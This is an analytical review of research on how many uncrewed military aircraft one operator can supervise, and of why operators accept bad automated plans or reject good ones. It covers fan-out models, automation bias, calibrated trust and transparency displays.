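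### From neglect time to fan-out

Researchers first worked out fan-out for ground robots, using two measurements. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft can patrol for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 20 seconds to give one. While that aircraft patrols, the operator has time to attend to six others. Counting the first aircraft as well,

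fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7

The operator attends to all seven aircraft in 140 seconds and returns to the first just as it needs help again, with no time to rest or think. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Five aircraft would occupy this operator for 100 of every 140 seconds, or 71%, so the practical limit might be four or five even if every request came exactly on time.

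The result also depends on what counts as acceptable. If a commander doesn't mind a surveillance drone circling for an extra three minutes, its neglect time rises from 120 to 300 seconds and the formula gives 16 aircraft, even though neither the drone nor the operator has become more capable.

### Three kinds of waiting

An aircraft that needs help rarely gets it at once, so Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula:

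fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft in the example waits 20 seconds, fan-out falls from 7 to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4. Aircraft wait for three reasons:

- The operator is working on this aircraft's problem. An aircraft heading for a threat keeps going while the operator studies the map and picks a new route. Interaction time already includes this wait, so the formula doesn't add it again.
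- The operator is busy with another aircraft, and this one has to queue. If each aircraft needs help a seventh of the time, independently of the others, there is a 10% chance at any moment that at least two out of four need it. With seven aircraft the chance is 26%.
- The operator hasn't noticed that the aircraft needs help.

Unnoticed problems should last longer as the number of aircraft grows, because the operator has more to check and less time for checking. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to look over one aircraft, and the operator does this only between requests for help. Those requests still take 20 seconds per aircraft in every 140. (The figures are illustrative.)

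| Aircraft | Time left for checking | One round of checks | Average wait before the operator notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 28 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 43% | 93 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 6 | 14% | 7 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

With seven aircraft, the operator would have no time to check any of them. An alarm helps if the software can detect the problem, such as a failing engine, but it won't sound when a route has become unsuitable because of something the software has no data on.

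Adding all waiting time to interaction time is a rough approximation because it treats waiting as time lost to the operator. That is reasonable when a problem goes unnoticed, but while one aircraft queues, the operator is doing useful work on another. The formula also uses waiting time to calculate the number of aircraft, although waiting time itself depends on that number. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many aircraft someone could handle.

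### What the formula leaves out

An air force that sizes its crews by average workload would have too few operators when many aircraft need attention at once, unless the aircraft can hold safely or divert by themselves. For example, if a storm closes the base that seven aircraft are returning to, all of them need a new plan immediately. The last one waits two minutes if the operator spends 20 seconds on each, or six minutes if each diversion takes a minute to work out.

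The formula also assumes that the operator has nothing else to do, but a fighter pilot who directs uncrewed jets also has to fly an aircraft. If flying takes 60% of the pilot's attention, 56 of every 140 seconds are left, enough for two wingmen at 20 seconds each. Even two is optimistic, because a pilot evading a missile may have no attention to spare for a full minute, and any wingman that needs help during that minute has to wait.

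### Four aircraft at once

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, nine of whom had some experience as pilots, each supervised four uncrewed aircraft that followed planned routes. The participants had to see that weapons were armed and fired within set times, and change the plan when a threat or a new target appeared. Each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Three people used each of four planning aids:

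- a table of times and targets
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested moving a target's deadline to relieve them
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds

Unnoticed waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 for queueing. Some participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling its target, and others let an aircraft fly into a threat area. Adding the waits to the formula cut the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on which aid participants used. The smallest cut, 36%, was for the software that fired by itself, so even people with much less to do overlooked aircraft that needed them.

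The researchers counted a wait as unnoticed when an aircraft needed help and the operator was inactive. An operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it would also have counted as inactive, so the figure may be too high. Every operator supervised four aircraft, so the experiment couldn't test whether waits grow with fleet size. Unnoticed waits did grow with the number of unexpected events, and a larger fleet would probably have more such events.

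In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell report that all four groups coped with 7 events in what appears to be the same experiment. With 13, scores generally fell, and the people whose aid predicted busy periods did significantly worse than everyone else.

That aid was supposed to spread out the work. Its forecasts were fairly reliable for the next five minutes but much less reliable for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, and overloaded participants gave both equal weight. They kept asking to postpone targets to perfect the schedule, and neglected what the aircraft were doing at the time. The aid's suggestions sometimes made things worse, because removing one clash could create another later.

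Some overloaded participants concentrated on a few aircraft and ignored the rest for a while. One man who worked on two at a time missed three targets, and one of his aircraft strayed slightly into a dangerous area. Others tried to keep up with all four. One of them left an aircraft circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a threat area before he gave up and ordered two home. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that temporarily ignoring some aircraft works better. With so few participants, this is plausible but not established. It also depends on the aircraft being safe to leave alone.

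Participants also destroyed targets that commanders had cancelled by text message, seven in the busier session and one in the quieter session. The busier session nominally gave each person three opportunities for this mistake instead of two, but the rate was still higher, at 7 out of 36 compared with 1 out of 24.

### From one vehicle to twelve

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares how many aircraft one person could supervise in earlier simulator experiments. Software kept the vehicles stable in every case. The experiments differed in who chose the route and who made decisions about the mission.

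| Vehicles | Choosing the route | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, little automation | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Software, with consent | Person | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Person | Software, with consent | 2 |
| Drones with a decision aid | Software, with consent or subject to veto | Software, with consent | 4 |
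| Combat drones | Software, with consent | Software, with consent | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software, with consent | Software offers a few options, or one for consent | 5 |
| Munitions that search for targets | Software alone | Software, with consent or subject to veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, with consent | 12 |
| Airliners under air traffic control | Software, subject to veto | Not applicable | 11 |

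When software needed consent for most decisions, one person could supervise four or five vehicles. Numbers of eight or more came only from experiments in which the software chose the route without needing consent, though in some of them a person could veto its choice. But the vehicles differed too, and some needed less from an operator. A cruise missile flies one way and has little fuel for changes of plan, so the operator does little beyond choosing a target, and an airliner has its own pilots.

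The experiments were not designed to answer the review's question, and the review estimated their levels of automation afterwards. In most of them, the maximum was the largest number of aircraft that an expert observer thought people had handled acceptably. Reviewers also disagree about the missile experiment, for which Chen and colleagues give a limit of 16. One review may be reporting the largest number that people managed comfortably, and the other the number at which their performance began to decline.

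The number of aircraft worth buying may be smaller than the number one person can manage. The review describes a model that scored missions by their total cost, counting fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. The best number of combat drones was between two and four, and performance fell markedly beyond about five. Up to that point an extra aircraft can reach targets that the others would miss, but beyond it the extra aircraft mostly adds to the queue for the operator's attention.

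### How often a planner should interrupt

Some of an operator's work comes from the team as a whole rather than from individual aircraft. In OPS-USERS, the MIT system that assigns tasks by auction, the operator approves one list of tasks for all the aircraft. The operator is prompted to review each new plan, but adding a drone does not necessarily add prompts. If comparing a new plan with the current one takes 10 seconds, a prompt every 30 seconds takes up a third of the operator's time, and a prompt every two minutes takes up 8%.

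In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often an automated planner should prompt people to consider a new plan. Prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and participants could accept, reject or edit each plan or ask for one at any time. Rapid replanning raised participants' workload and lowered the performance of the whole system, including when they ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative.

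One remedy is to let operators choose the interval. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial that they could set from 1 to 360 seconds or switch off. Each completed three 15-minute missions, which began with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Average interval over the mission | Median |
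|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

Participants kept the interval between prompts close to its initial setting, and missions that began with frequent prompts had significantly worse results. Clare and colleagues found that participants managed to moderate their own workload, but the interval they changed most often was the longest one, which they tended to shorten. An operator's preference is therefore a poor guide to the best setting, and whoever chooses the default has considerable influence over the mission.

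### Predicting the effect of a new design

Fan-out reduces an operator's work to a few averages. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme) presents a simulation that keeps more detail. The simulation uses recorded missions to estimate what a vehicle does while the operator attends to it, what it does when left alone, how long the operator takes to move to another vehicle, and which vehicle the operator picks. It then runs thousands of simulated missions by drawing on those records.

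To test it, 64 people directed simulated vehicles that fetched objects from a building. After eight minutes the building exploded, destroying any vehicle still inside. Each person did this with two, four, six and eight vehicles. To pick up an object, the operator had to find an American city on a map, which stood in for the work of interpreting camera images. One group of 16 had no help. A second had software that suggested cities and was right 70 to 75% of the time. A third had vehicles that chose their own destinations if the operator left them idle for 15 seconds, and a fourth had both aids.

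Teams collected more objects as they grew from two vehicles to six, but going from six to eight made no significant difference. They also lost more vehicles as they grew to six. The score counted a lost vehicle as no worse than a missed object. Losing a jet would usually matter far more to an air force, so its best team could be smaller than the highest-scoring team here.

The researchers built their model from the group without aids and used it to predict the results of the other three. For example, they measured separately that the city-finding software saved about five seconds per search, and shortened the recorded searches by that amount. Of the 24 predictions (two measures for each of three groups at four team sizes), 22 fell within the 95% confidence interval of the real result. Those intervals are fairly wide because each group had only 16 people, and the researchers had corrected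 the predictions for known errors in the model before comparing them with the real results.

Both of the model's wrong predictions were too optimistic. Four-vehicle teams with both aids collected fewer objects than predicted. Two-vehicle teams that could choose their own destinations lost more vehicles than predicted, possibly because people trusted them too much, though Crandall and colleagues say they have no evidence for this. The model cannot represent a change in trust because it assumes that people given a new aid otherwise behave as before. It also assumes that vehicles work independently and that the operator deals with one at a time, so it would have to be changed to describe jets attacking together.

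The model's predictions suggest that automation helps more in bigger teams. The two aids together raised the predicted score by 16% with two vehicles and by 59% with eight. A designer could use estimates like these to decide which aid to build first, before paying for trials with trained operators.

### Pilots with wingmen

Most of the people in these experiments sat at a desk, but a pilot who directs CCAs also has to fly their own aircraft. In *Wired Wingmen*, Metcalfe (2025) discusses the risk of "helmet fire", in which incoming data overwhelms a fighter pilot.

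Automating the pilot's own jet could free some attention. But as *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) points out, the pilot then has to divide that attention between monitoring the jet's automation and everything else. In fan-out terms, the pilot's own aircraft becomes one more to supervise, and missing a problem there has the most serious consequences for the pilot.

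Flight demonstrations have so far used few wingmen. Operator Performance Lab (2026), at the University of Iowa, describes a test with Lockheed Martin in which one aircraft commanded two stand-ins for CCAs from a tablet. The stand-ins flew a patrol, engaged virtual threats and returned to base autonomously. Lockheed Martin says in its summary that such systems can reduce a pilot's workload, but gives no measurement or baseline. Supervising two autonomous wingmen is surely less work than steering two, but it could still be more work than flying without wingmen. The accounts of the Eglin flights with Valkyries give no workload scores either.

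The US Navy has had F-35 pilots work with simulated CCAs. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* presents this as a way to develop tactics rather than to find out how many CCAs a pilot can direct.

In a simulator experiment, pilots supervised four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) while flying a next-generation fighter. They reported no difference in mental workload between teams of similar CCAs and teams of dissimilar ones. This begins to fill a gap in the older research, which had almost always used identical vehicles. But every mission had four CCAs, so the experiment can't show whether four were too many or whether two would have been easier.

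Training may help by shortening interaction time. In another experiment, 40 military aircrew flew a virtual-reality mission in which autonomous aircraft proposed targets for them to validate. Those who had practised validating targets for 45 minutes made fewer errors and responded faster than those who had not. Both groups reported about the same drop in workload, so pilots' own workload ratings may miss a real improvement in performance.

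These results are compatible with the older estimate of four or five vehicles per person under management by consent, but they don't confirm it, because the researchers gave pilots two or four wingmen and didn't keep adding more until performance fell. To find a limit, they could ask the same pilots to fly comparable missions with one, two, four and six wingmen, as Crandall and colleagues did with ground vehicles, and record how long each wingman waited for its pilot to notice that it needed help.

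## Why operators accept bad plans

An operator with plenty of time and only one aircraft to supervise can still approve a bad plan. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which people diagnosed faults with help from software that was occasionally wrong. The software improved their work overall, so relying on it most of the time made sense, but about half of them also followed it when it was wrong. People also reject good plans because a machine made them or because they can't see the reasons behind them.

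### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, the operator fails to act because no alarm sounded. For example, the operator of a helicopter on a supply flight may not notice a fuel leak if the software gives no warning. In an *error of commission*, the operator follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to land in a field that the unit's own map marks as mined.

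*Complacency* means checking the software less often than its record warrants, and so missing problems it fails to detect. Automation bias also covers following the software's advice despite having seen evidence against it. The two overlap in errors of omission. After an accident, it may be impossible to tell whether the operator never looked at the fuel gauge or looked and trusted the software instead.

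An operator can approve a bad plan without being biased or complacent. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) treats reliance on an aid as bias only when it exceeds what the aid's reliability justifies. If one plan in 1,000 is bad and a check takes an hour, approving plans unchecked may be sensible, even though it occasionally lets a bad one through.

The standard for judging an operator is *calibrated trust*, which means matching reliance on the planner to its reliability in the current conditions. Suppose a planner is right 98% of the time over well-mapped terrain but only 70% of the time where threat reports are old. An operator who treats it as 90% reliable everywhere will check too much over the mapped terrain and too little where the reports are old, even if 90% is the correct average.

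### How a bad plan gets through

A finished plan makes people less likely to look for another. In *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning*, Layton, Smith and colleagues (1992) tested three versions of a route-planning program on 30 airline pilots in a simulation. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route and the program calculated its consequences, such as fuel use. In the most automated version, the program also proposed a route unprompted.

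The planner was brittle, and in one situation it produced a poor route. Pilots who received this route without asking for it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to work out a route themselves. *Design of a System for Cooperative Problem-Solving En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) gives the fullest account of the experiment. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who were influenced in the same way even though they plan routes for a living.

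Once a route is on the screen, the pilot's task changes from finding a good route to finding faults in that one. The pilot will probably examine a storm near that route and may never consider routes on the other side of the map. This makes a mediocre plan, which has no obvious fault, harder to catch than an absurd one.

Checking also takes time, and people in a hurry use less of the evidence. In a 2007 study that Chen and colleagues summarise, pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately because they relied on the most prominent cues. In another experiment, people with little time to redirect a missile often picked one that could do the job but was not the best. Accepting a good-enough plan is reasonable when the effort of finding a better one would outweigh the benefit, but only if the operator has some evidence that the plan is good enough beyond the fact that the software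 proposed it.

When a planner has been reliable for a long time, operators don't expect it to fail, and they rarely find a problem when they check its plans. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes two minutes and never misses a bad plan. The operator spends about 200 minutes checking for each bad plan found if one plan in 100 is bad, and more than 33 hours if one in 1,000 is. An operator could work for weeks without a check changing a plan.

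*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people in experiments made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A consistently accurate aid may still do less harm overall, because it gives people fewer wrong answers to follow.

### Experiments in the cockpit

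The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both kinds of error in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students did a simplified flying task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

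When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without it. Unaided students rarely missed these events, so the events were not especially hard to notice, and the students with the computer had probably stopped looking for them. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

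Mosier and Skitka also tested airline pilots, who made both kinds of error despite their experience. In one test, pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. Some of those who shut the engine down later remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown. This is a problem for accident investigators, because an operator may sincerely but wrongly report having checked.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 also had an organisational cause, which suggests that an army can build overreliance on automation into its routines. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in the missile system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An automated aid made the initial error, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings helped make it fatal. If procedures require a crew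 to leave a system on automatic, the crew may accept its output out of obedience rather than any bias of their own. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, and blame the organisation when its rules require more trust than a machine's accuracy warrants.

### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

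Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They measured AI background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. These figures are estimates from a statistical model that holds other differences constant. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

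The curve shows how often advice changed people's minds, including when they switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it isn't a direct measure of automation bias. The top of the curve also rests on few people, because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's questions about AI technology correctly. The results give some reason to worry about operators who have had a brief introduction to AI, but they do not show that such operators make the most mistakes.

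In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which people switched to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusting for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
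| Switched when the source was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to whether the source had been tested, which is closer to calibrated trust than believing or doubting every source equally. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference.

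Education is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of selection. West Point chooses its students, and these cadets volunteered for the survey in return for a small bonus on their course. The public also answered three years earlier, when AI tools were less common. The public's 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. However, adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap.

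Both groups in this experiment followed wrong advice much less often than the students in the cockpit study. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the order of events may partly explain the difference. Participants in the aircraft task gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the pilots with the most automated flight-planning program saw a route before they had made one themselves. The aircraft task also tested only errors of commission, because participants always knew they had an aircraft to identify and so could not make errors of omission.

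Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more prone to distrust than to overreliance. Their own figures make this conclusion doubtful. They count 229 rejections by cadets in 516 trials, but the advice was right in only about half of those trials, or 258. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in nearly 90% of the 258. If the cadets were as accurate as they were during practice, their first answers would have been wrong in only about 60. Most of the "rejections" were therefore probably trials in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

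### Telling people to trust the planner less

One way to reduce overreliance might be to make operators more suspicious of the planner. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, tested this with OPS-USERS, the MIT system that assigns tasks to drones and boats. Each of 48 participants supervised four simulated vehicles in two 20-minute missions. Before starting, a third of them read six favourable comments by earlier users of the planner, a third read six critical ones, and the rest read none.

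Before the missions, people who had read the favourable comments rated their trust 14% higher than people who had read nothing and 21% higher than people who had read the critical comments. The critical comments did not lower trust significantly compared with reading nothing. By the end of the experiment, trust no longer differed significantly between the three groups, presumably because people's own experience with the planner now mattered more to them than other people's opinions.

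The comments made no significant difference to the area the vehicles searched, the main measure of success. But participants destroyed a target by mistake in 14 of the 96 missions, and 11 of those missions were run by the people who had read the criticism. Some of these mistakes were attacks on friendly targets, and others were attacks made despite an order to wait.

Clare thinks these participants probably had less attention to spare. In two of the five tests of how quickly people answered messages, they took 61% and 46% longer than people who had read favourable comments. They may have missed the order or misread a target's identity while second-guessing the planner. Frustration is another possible explanation. In either case, distrust of the planner did not make people more careful about the decision to attack, which was theirs to make.

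Among the 18 participants who played video games at least weekly, the critical comments seemed to help. Gamers who had read them searched 66.0% of the area, compared with 59.6% for gamers who had read the favourable ones. A later article on the experiment, *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, reports this as a 10% improvement and says that changing people's trust substantially affected performance.

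That is too strong, because only 11 gamers had read either set of comments, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if the comments had no effect. The gamers were also just one subgroup of an experiment that found no effect on area among participants as a whole. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment with gamers, who began with more trust in the planner than other people did.

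Clare also compared the missions that covered the most ground with those that covered the least. In the best missions, people started with moderate trust in the planner and kept it at about the same level. In the worst, they started with more trust and lost it along the way. Clare argues that by then it was too late to recover. People may also have lost trust because the mission was already going badly.

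Pressure to do better didn't help either. Clare showed half of the participants a performance target that most of them could not reach and told them it was the average of earlier users. The others saw an easier target. The people with the harder target did not search more ground. Their confidence in their own performance was 30% lower, and 79% of them wrote about feeling pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the others.

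One participant wrote that when a lot was happening, it was "easier to just trust" the planner. This kind of reliance comes from a heavy workload and may have little to do with what the operator believes about the planner. Even if an air force convinced such an operator that the planner can make mistakes, they might still approve its plans whenever they were busy.

### Rejecting good plans

Military participants have tended to be warier of automation than civilians, but wariness protects operators from bad plans only if they are warier of bad plans than of good ones. On balance, the West Point cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. By the end of Clare's experiment, the five people with military experience trusted the planner much less than the other 43 did, though five is too few to prove anything.

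Operators can lose trust in a planner that is working properly. About a third of Clare's participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with the planner's choices. Some said they trusted it less whenever a vehicle took an unexpected path. Sometimes they were right, because the planner's schedules were not always the best available. But the planner also accounted for fuel and speed, and a person who ignored these could send a drone on a task it would have to abandon.

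A single visible mistake can also do lasting damage to an operator's trust. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a system less after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. An operator who remembers one absurd route may reject later sensible ones.

The harm from rejecting a good plan is harder to see than the harm from accepting a bad one. Investigators can examine an approved route if the helicopter crashes, but if an operator rejects a good route and the supplies arrive two hours late, nobody may ever learn that the first plan would have worked. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people also blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an operator who worries about blame has a reason to reject a plan.

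Their example of the harm distrust can do is the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, Aegis, the ship's combat system, recognised that the plane was an airliner, but the crew trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. The case shows that putting a person in charge of a weapon does not rule out failure by either the machine or the person. It is a less certain example of distrust, because people under extreme stress may misread a display or fail to take it in even if they do not distrust it.

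*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of flight tests conducted between 2021 and 2023 by Ribbit, a Canadian company that makes software for optionally piloted aircraft. The aircraft was a small two-seater that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself.

Wang and colleagues compare the crew's trust in the software with a threshold, the amount of trust the crew need at that moment to leave the software in charge. In this model, the pilot intervenes when the threshold exceeds the crew's trust. Perceived risk raises the threshold, so a pilot can take over without losing any confidence in the software.

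| Phase | Threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Low | Pilots sometimes took over because the software drove too gently for them |
| Take-off | Rising with speed, risk and workload | The pilot's hands hovered over the switch that disengages the software |
| Cruise | Lower and steady | Trust grew slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
| Landing | Highest | The crew demanded the most from the software as the aircraft neared the ground |

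In the only intervention that Wang and colleagues plot in detail, a pilot took over during a taxi after growing impatient with the software's cautious acceleration and braking. There was no danger, and the engineers watching could see that the software was behaving as they had designed it. A company would be wrong to count every such takeover as a sign that its aircraft was unsafe.

Some test flights required the aircraft to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they flew the maneuver themselves than when the software did, although they knew the software had finer control. The software's record didn't justify this distrust, but a pilot with a hand on the stick can stop the movement at once and may reasonably value that.

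Only five people, three engineers and two pilots, rated their own trust, and they did so after the flights by reviewing videos and flight data. They also inferred that trust partly from the takeovers and the pilots' body language, so using the ratings to explain the takeovers is partly circular. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit. The flights support the idea that people want more from automation when the stakes rise, but they can't show how much trust a pilot needs before leaving the software in control.

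### One hundred plans

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the effects of accepting bad plans and rejecting good ones combine. Suppose a planner produces 100 plans, of which 5 are bad and will fail. The operator catches half of the bad plans but wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. The operator replaces each rejected plan with a new one, which has a 20% chance of failing.

- Of the 5 bad plans, 2.5 get past the operator and fail.
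- The operator rejects the other 2.5 bad plans and 9.5 of the 95 good ones, or 12 in all. Of the 12 replacements, 20% fail, which adds 2.4 failures.

The total is 4.9 failures, compared with 5 if nobody had supervised the planner. The operator caught half of the bad plans, but failures among the replacement plans cancelled out nearly all the benefit. If the operator had rejected only 2% of the good plans and still caught half of the bad ones, there would have been about 3.4 failures.

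This improvement requires better *discrimination*, the ability to tell bad plans from good ones. Suppose bad plans look more suspicious to the operator than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The operator's trust determines how suspicious a plan must look before they reject it. More trust would not be enough, because a more trusting operator rejects fewer good plans but also accepts more bad ones. The table assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread.

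| Operator | Bad plans caught | Good plans rejected | Failures per 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Original operator | 50% | 10% | 4.9 |
| Same discrimination, more trusting | 22% | 2% | 4.5 |
| Same discrimination, more suspicious | 78% | 30% | 7.6 |
| Better discrimination | 50% | 2% | 3.4 |

The more suspicious operator catches over three-quarters of the bad plans but still has by far the worst record. If operators can tell good plans from bad only as well as the original operator, changing how much they trust the planner cannot bring failures much below 4.5. This makes the result of Clare's experiment less surprising, because comments that praise or criticise a planner do not help anyone recognise which of its plans are bad.

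The example treats all failures as equally serious. As with overriding a surprising manoeuvre, the operator should be more suspicious when a bad plan could do much more harm than a failed replacement. The operator can also ask the planner for another route or correct a single leg instead of making a new route, and those changes might fail less than 20% of the time. But in each case, an operator who was better at telling bad plans from good ones could catch the same number of bad plans while rejecting fewer good ones.

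Supervision also becomes harder to justify as planners improve. In this example, it reduces failures only if

share of bad plans caught ÷ share of good plans rejected > (0.2 × good plans) ÷ (0.8 × bad plans)

The 0.2 is the failure rate of the operator's own plans, and the 0.8 is their success rate. With 5 bad plans in 100, the operator has to be at least 4.75 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one to avoid adding failures. The original operator's ratio is 5, just above that minimum. If engineers improved the planner until only 1 plan in 100 was bad, the ratio would have to be nearly 25. The original operator would then increase failures from 1 to about 2.6 per 100 plans, and the operator with better discrimination would only break even.

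## What helps operators judge a plan

To tell a planner's good plans from bad ones, an operator needs to know what the planner took into account or have something to compare the plan with. Researchers have tried displays that explain each plan, familiar tactics that operators can call by name, and software that checks plans against written rules. They have also varied how operators give permission. For aircraft flown by trained agents, one test pilot wants a new kind of manual, and the US Air Force is trying out a tool for querying the aircraft's record after a flight.

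### Displays that give reasons

Human-factors researchers call a display *transparent* if it helps an operator understand what the software intends, why, and with what likely result. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided this information into three levels, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness. For a supply flight, they might look like this:

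| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft's state, goal and proposed action | Flying to the clearing by the western valley, arriving at 14:20 |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind the proposal | The eastern valley is 12 minutes quicker, but a patrol reported a missile launcher there |
| 3 | The predicted outcome and how uncertain it is | Lands with 25 minutes of fuel left, or 15 if the headwind strengthens |

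An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome, not the reasons. Extra information also takes time to read, so Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency. To limit this, they suggested having software calculate a plan's chance of success and using pictures, such as icons whose size shows the time to a target.

Chen and colleagues did not expect a transparent display always to increase trust. If a planner is unreliable, a good display should make operators trust it less. They also count it as an error when an operator rejects a wrong plan and replaces it with another wrong one, as sometimes happened in the example of 100 plans.

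In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested the model on people who directed a mixed team of simulated uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software offered two plans and recommended one. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the recommendation was wrong in three of every eight. The software made these mistakes because its calculations left out information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants received that information in messages, mixed with others that didn't matter.

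The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the reasons for them, in text and in a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also showed the software's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that people accepted 87% of the correct recommendations when the display showed the reasons for them, 11 percentage points more than with the basic display. When the display also showed uncertainty, they accepted 89%, which was not a significant further gain. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reports that people also rejected more of the wrong recommendations with both of the fuller displays, but doesn't give the rates. Neither workload nor response time increased.

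Designers would hope for this result, because operators who correctly accept more plans and correctly reject more plans are better at telling good ones from bad. But software that is wrong three times in eight gives people constant practice at catching its errors. Operators of a planner that fails once in 100 plans might stop reading the reasons. The participants also had the information that the software lacked. An operator whose only source is the planner's own display would have less to check the reasons against.

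### How much to explain

Later experiments agree less about the effects of showing uncertainty. Barnes and colleagues summarise a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues in which telling people what the software was unsure of improved their decisions, most clearly by helping them reject wrong recommendations. Bhaskara notes that participants also rated the display as less usable when it included this information, so a designer who relied on their ratings might have removed it.

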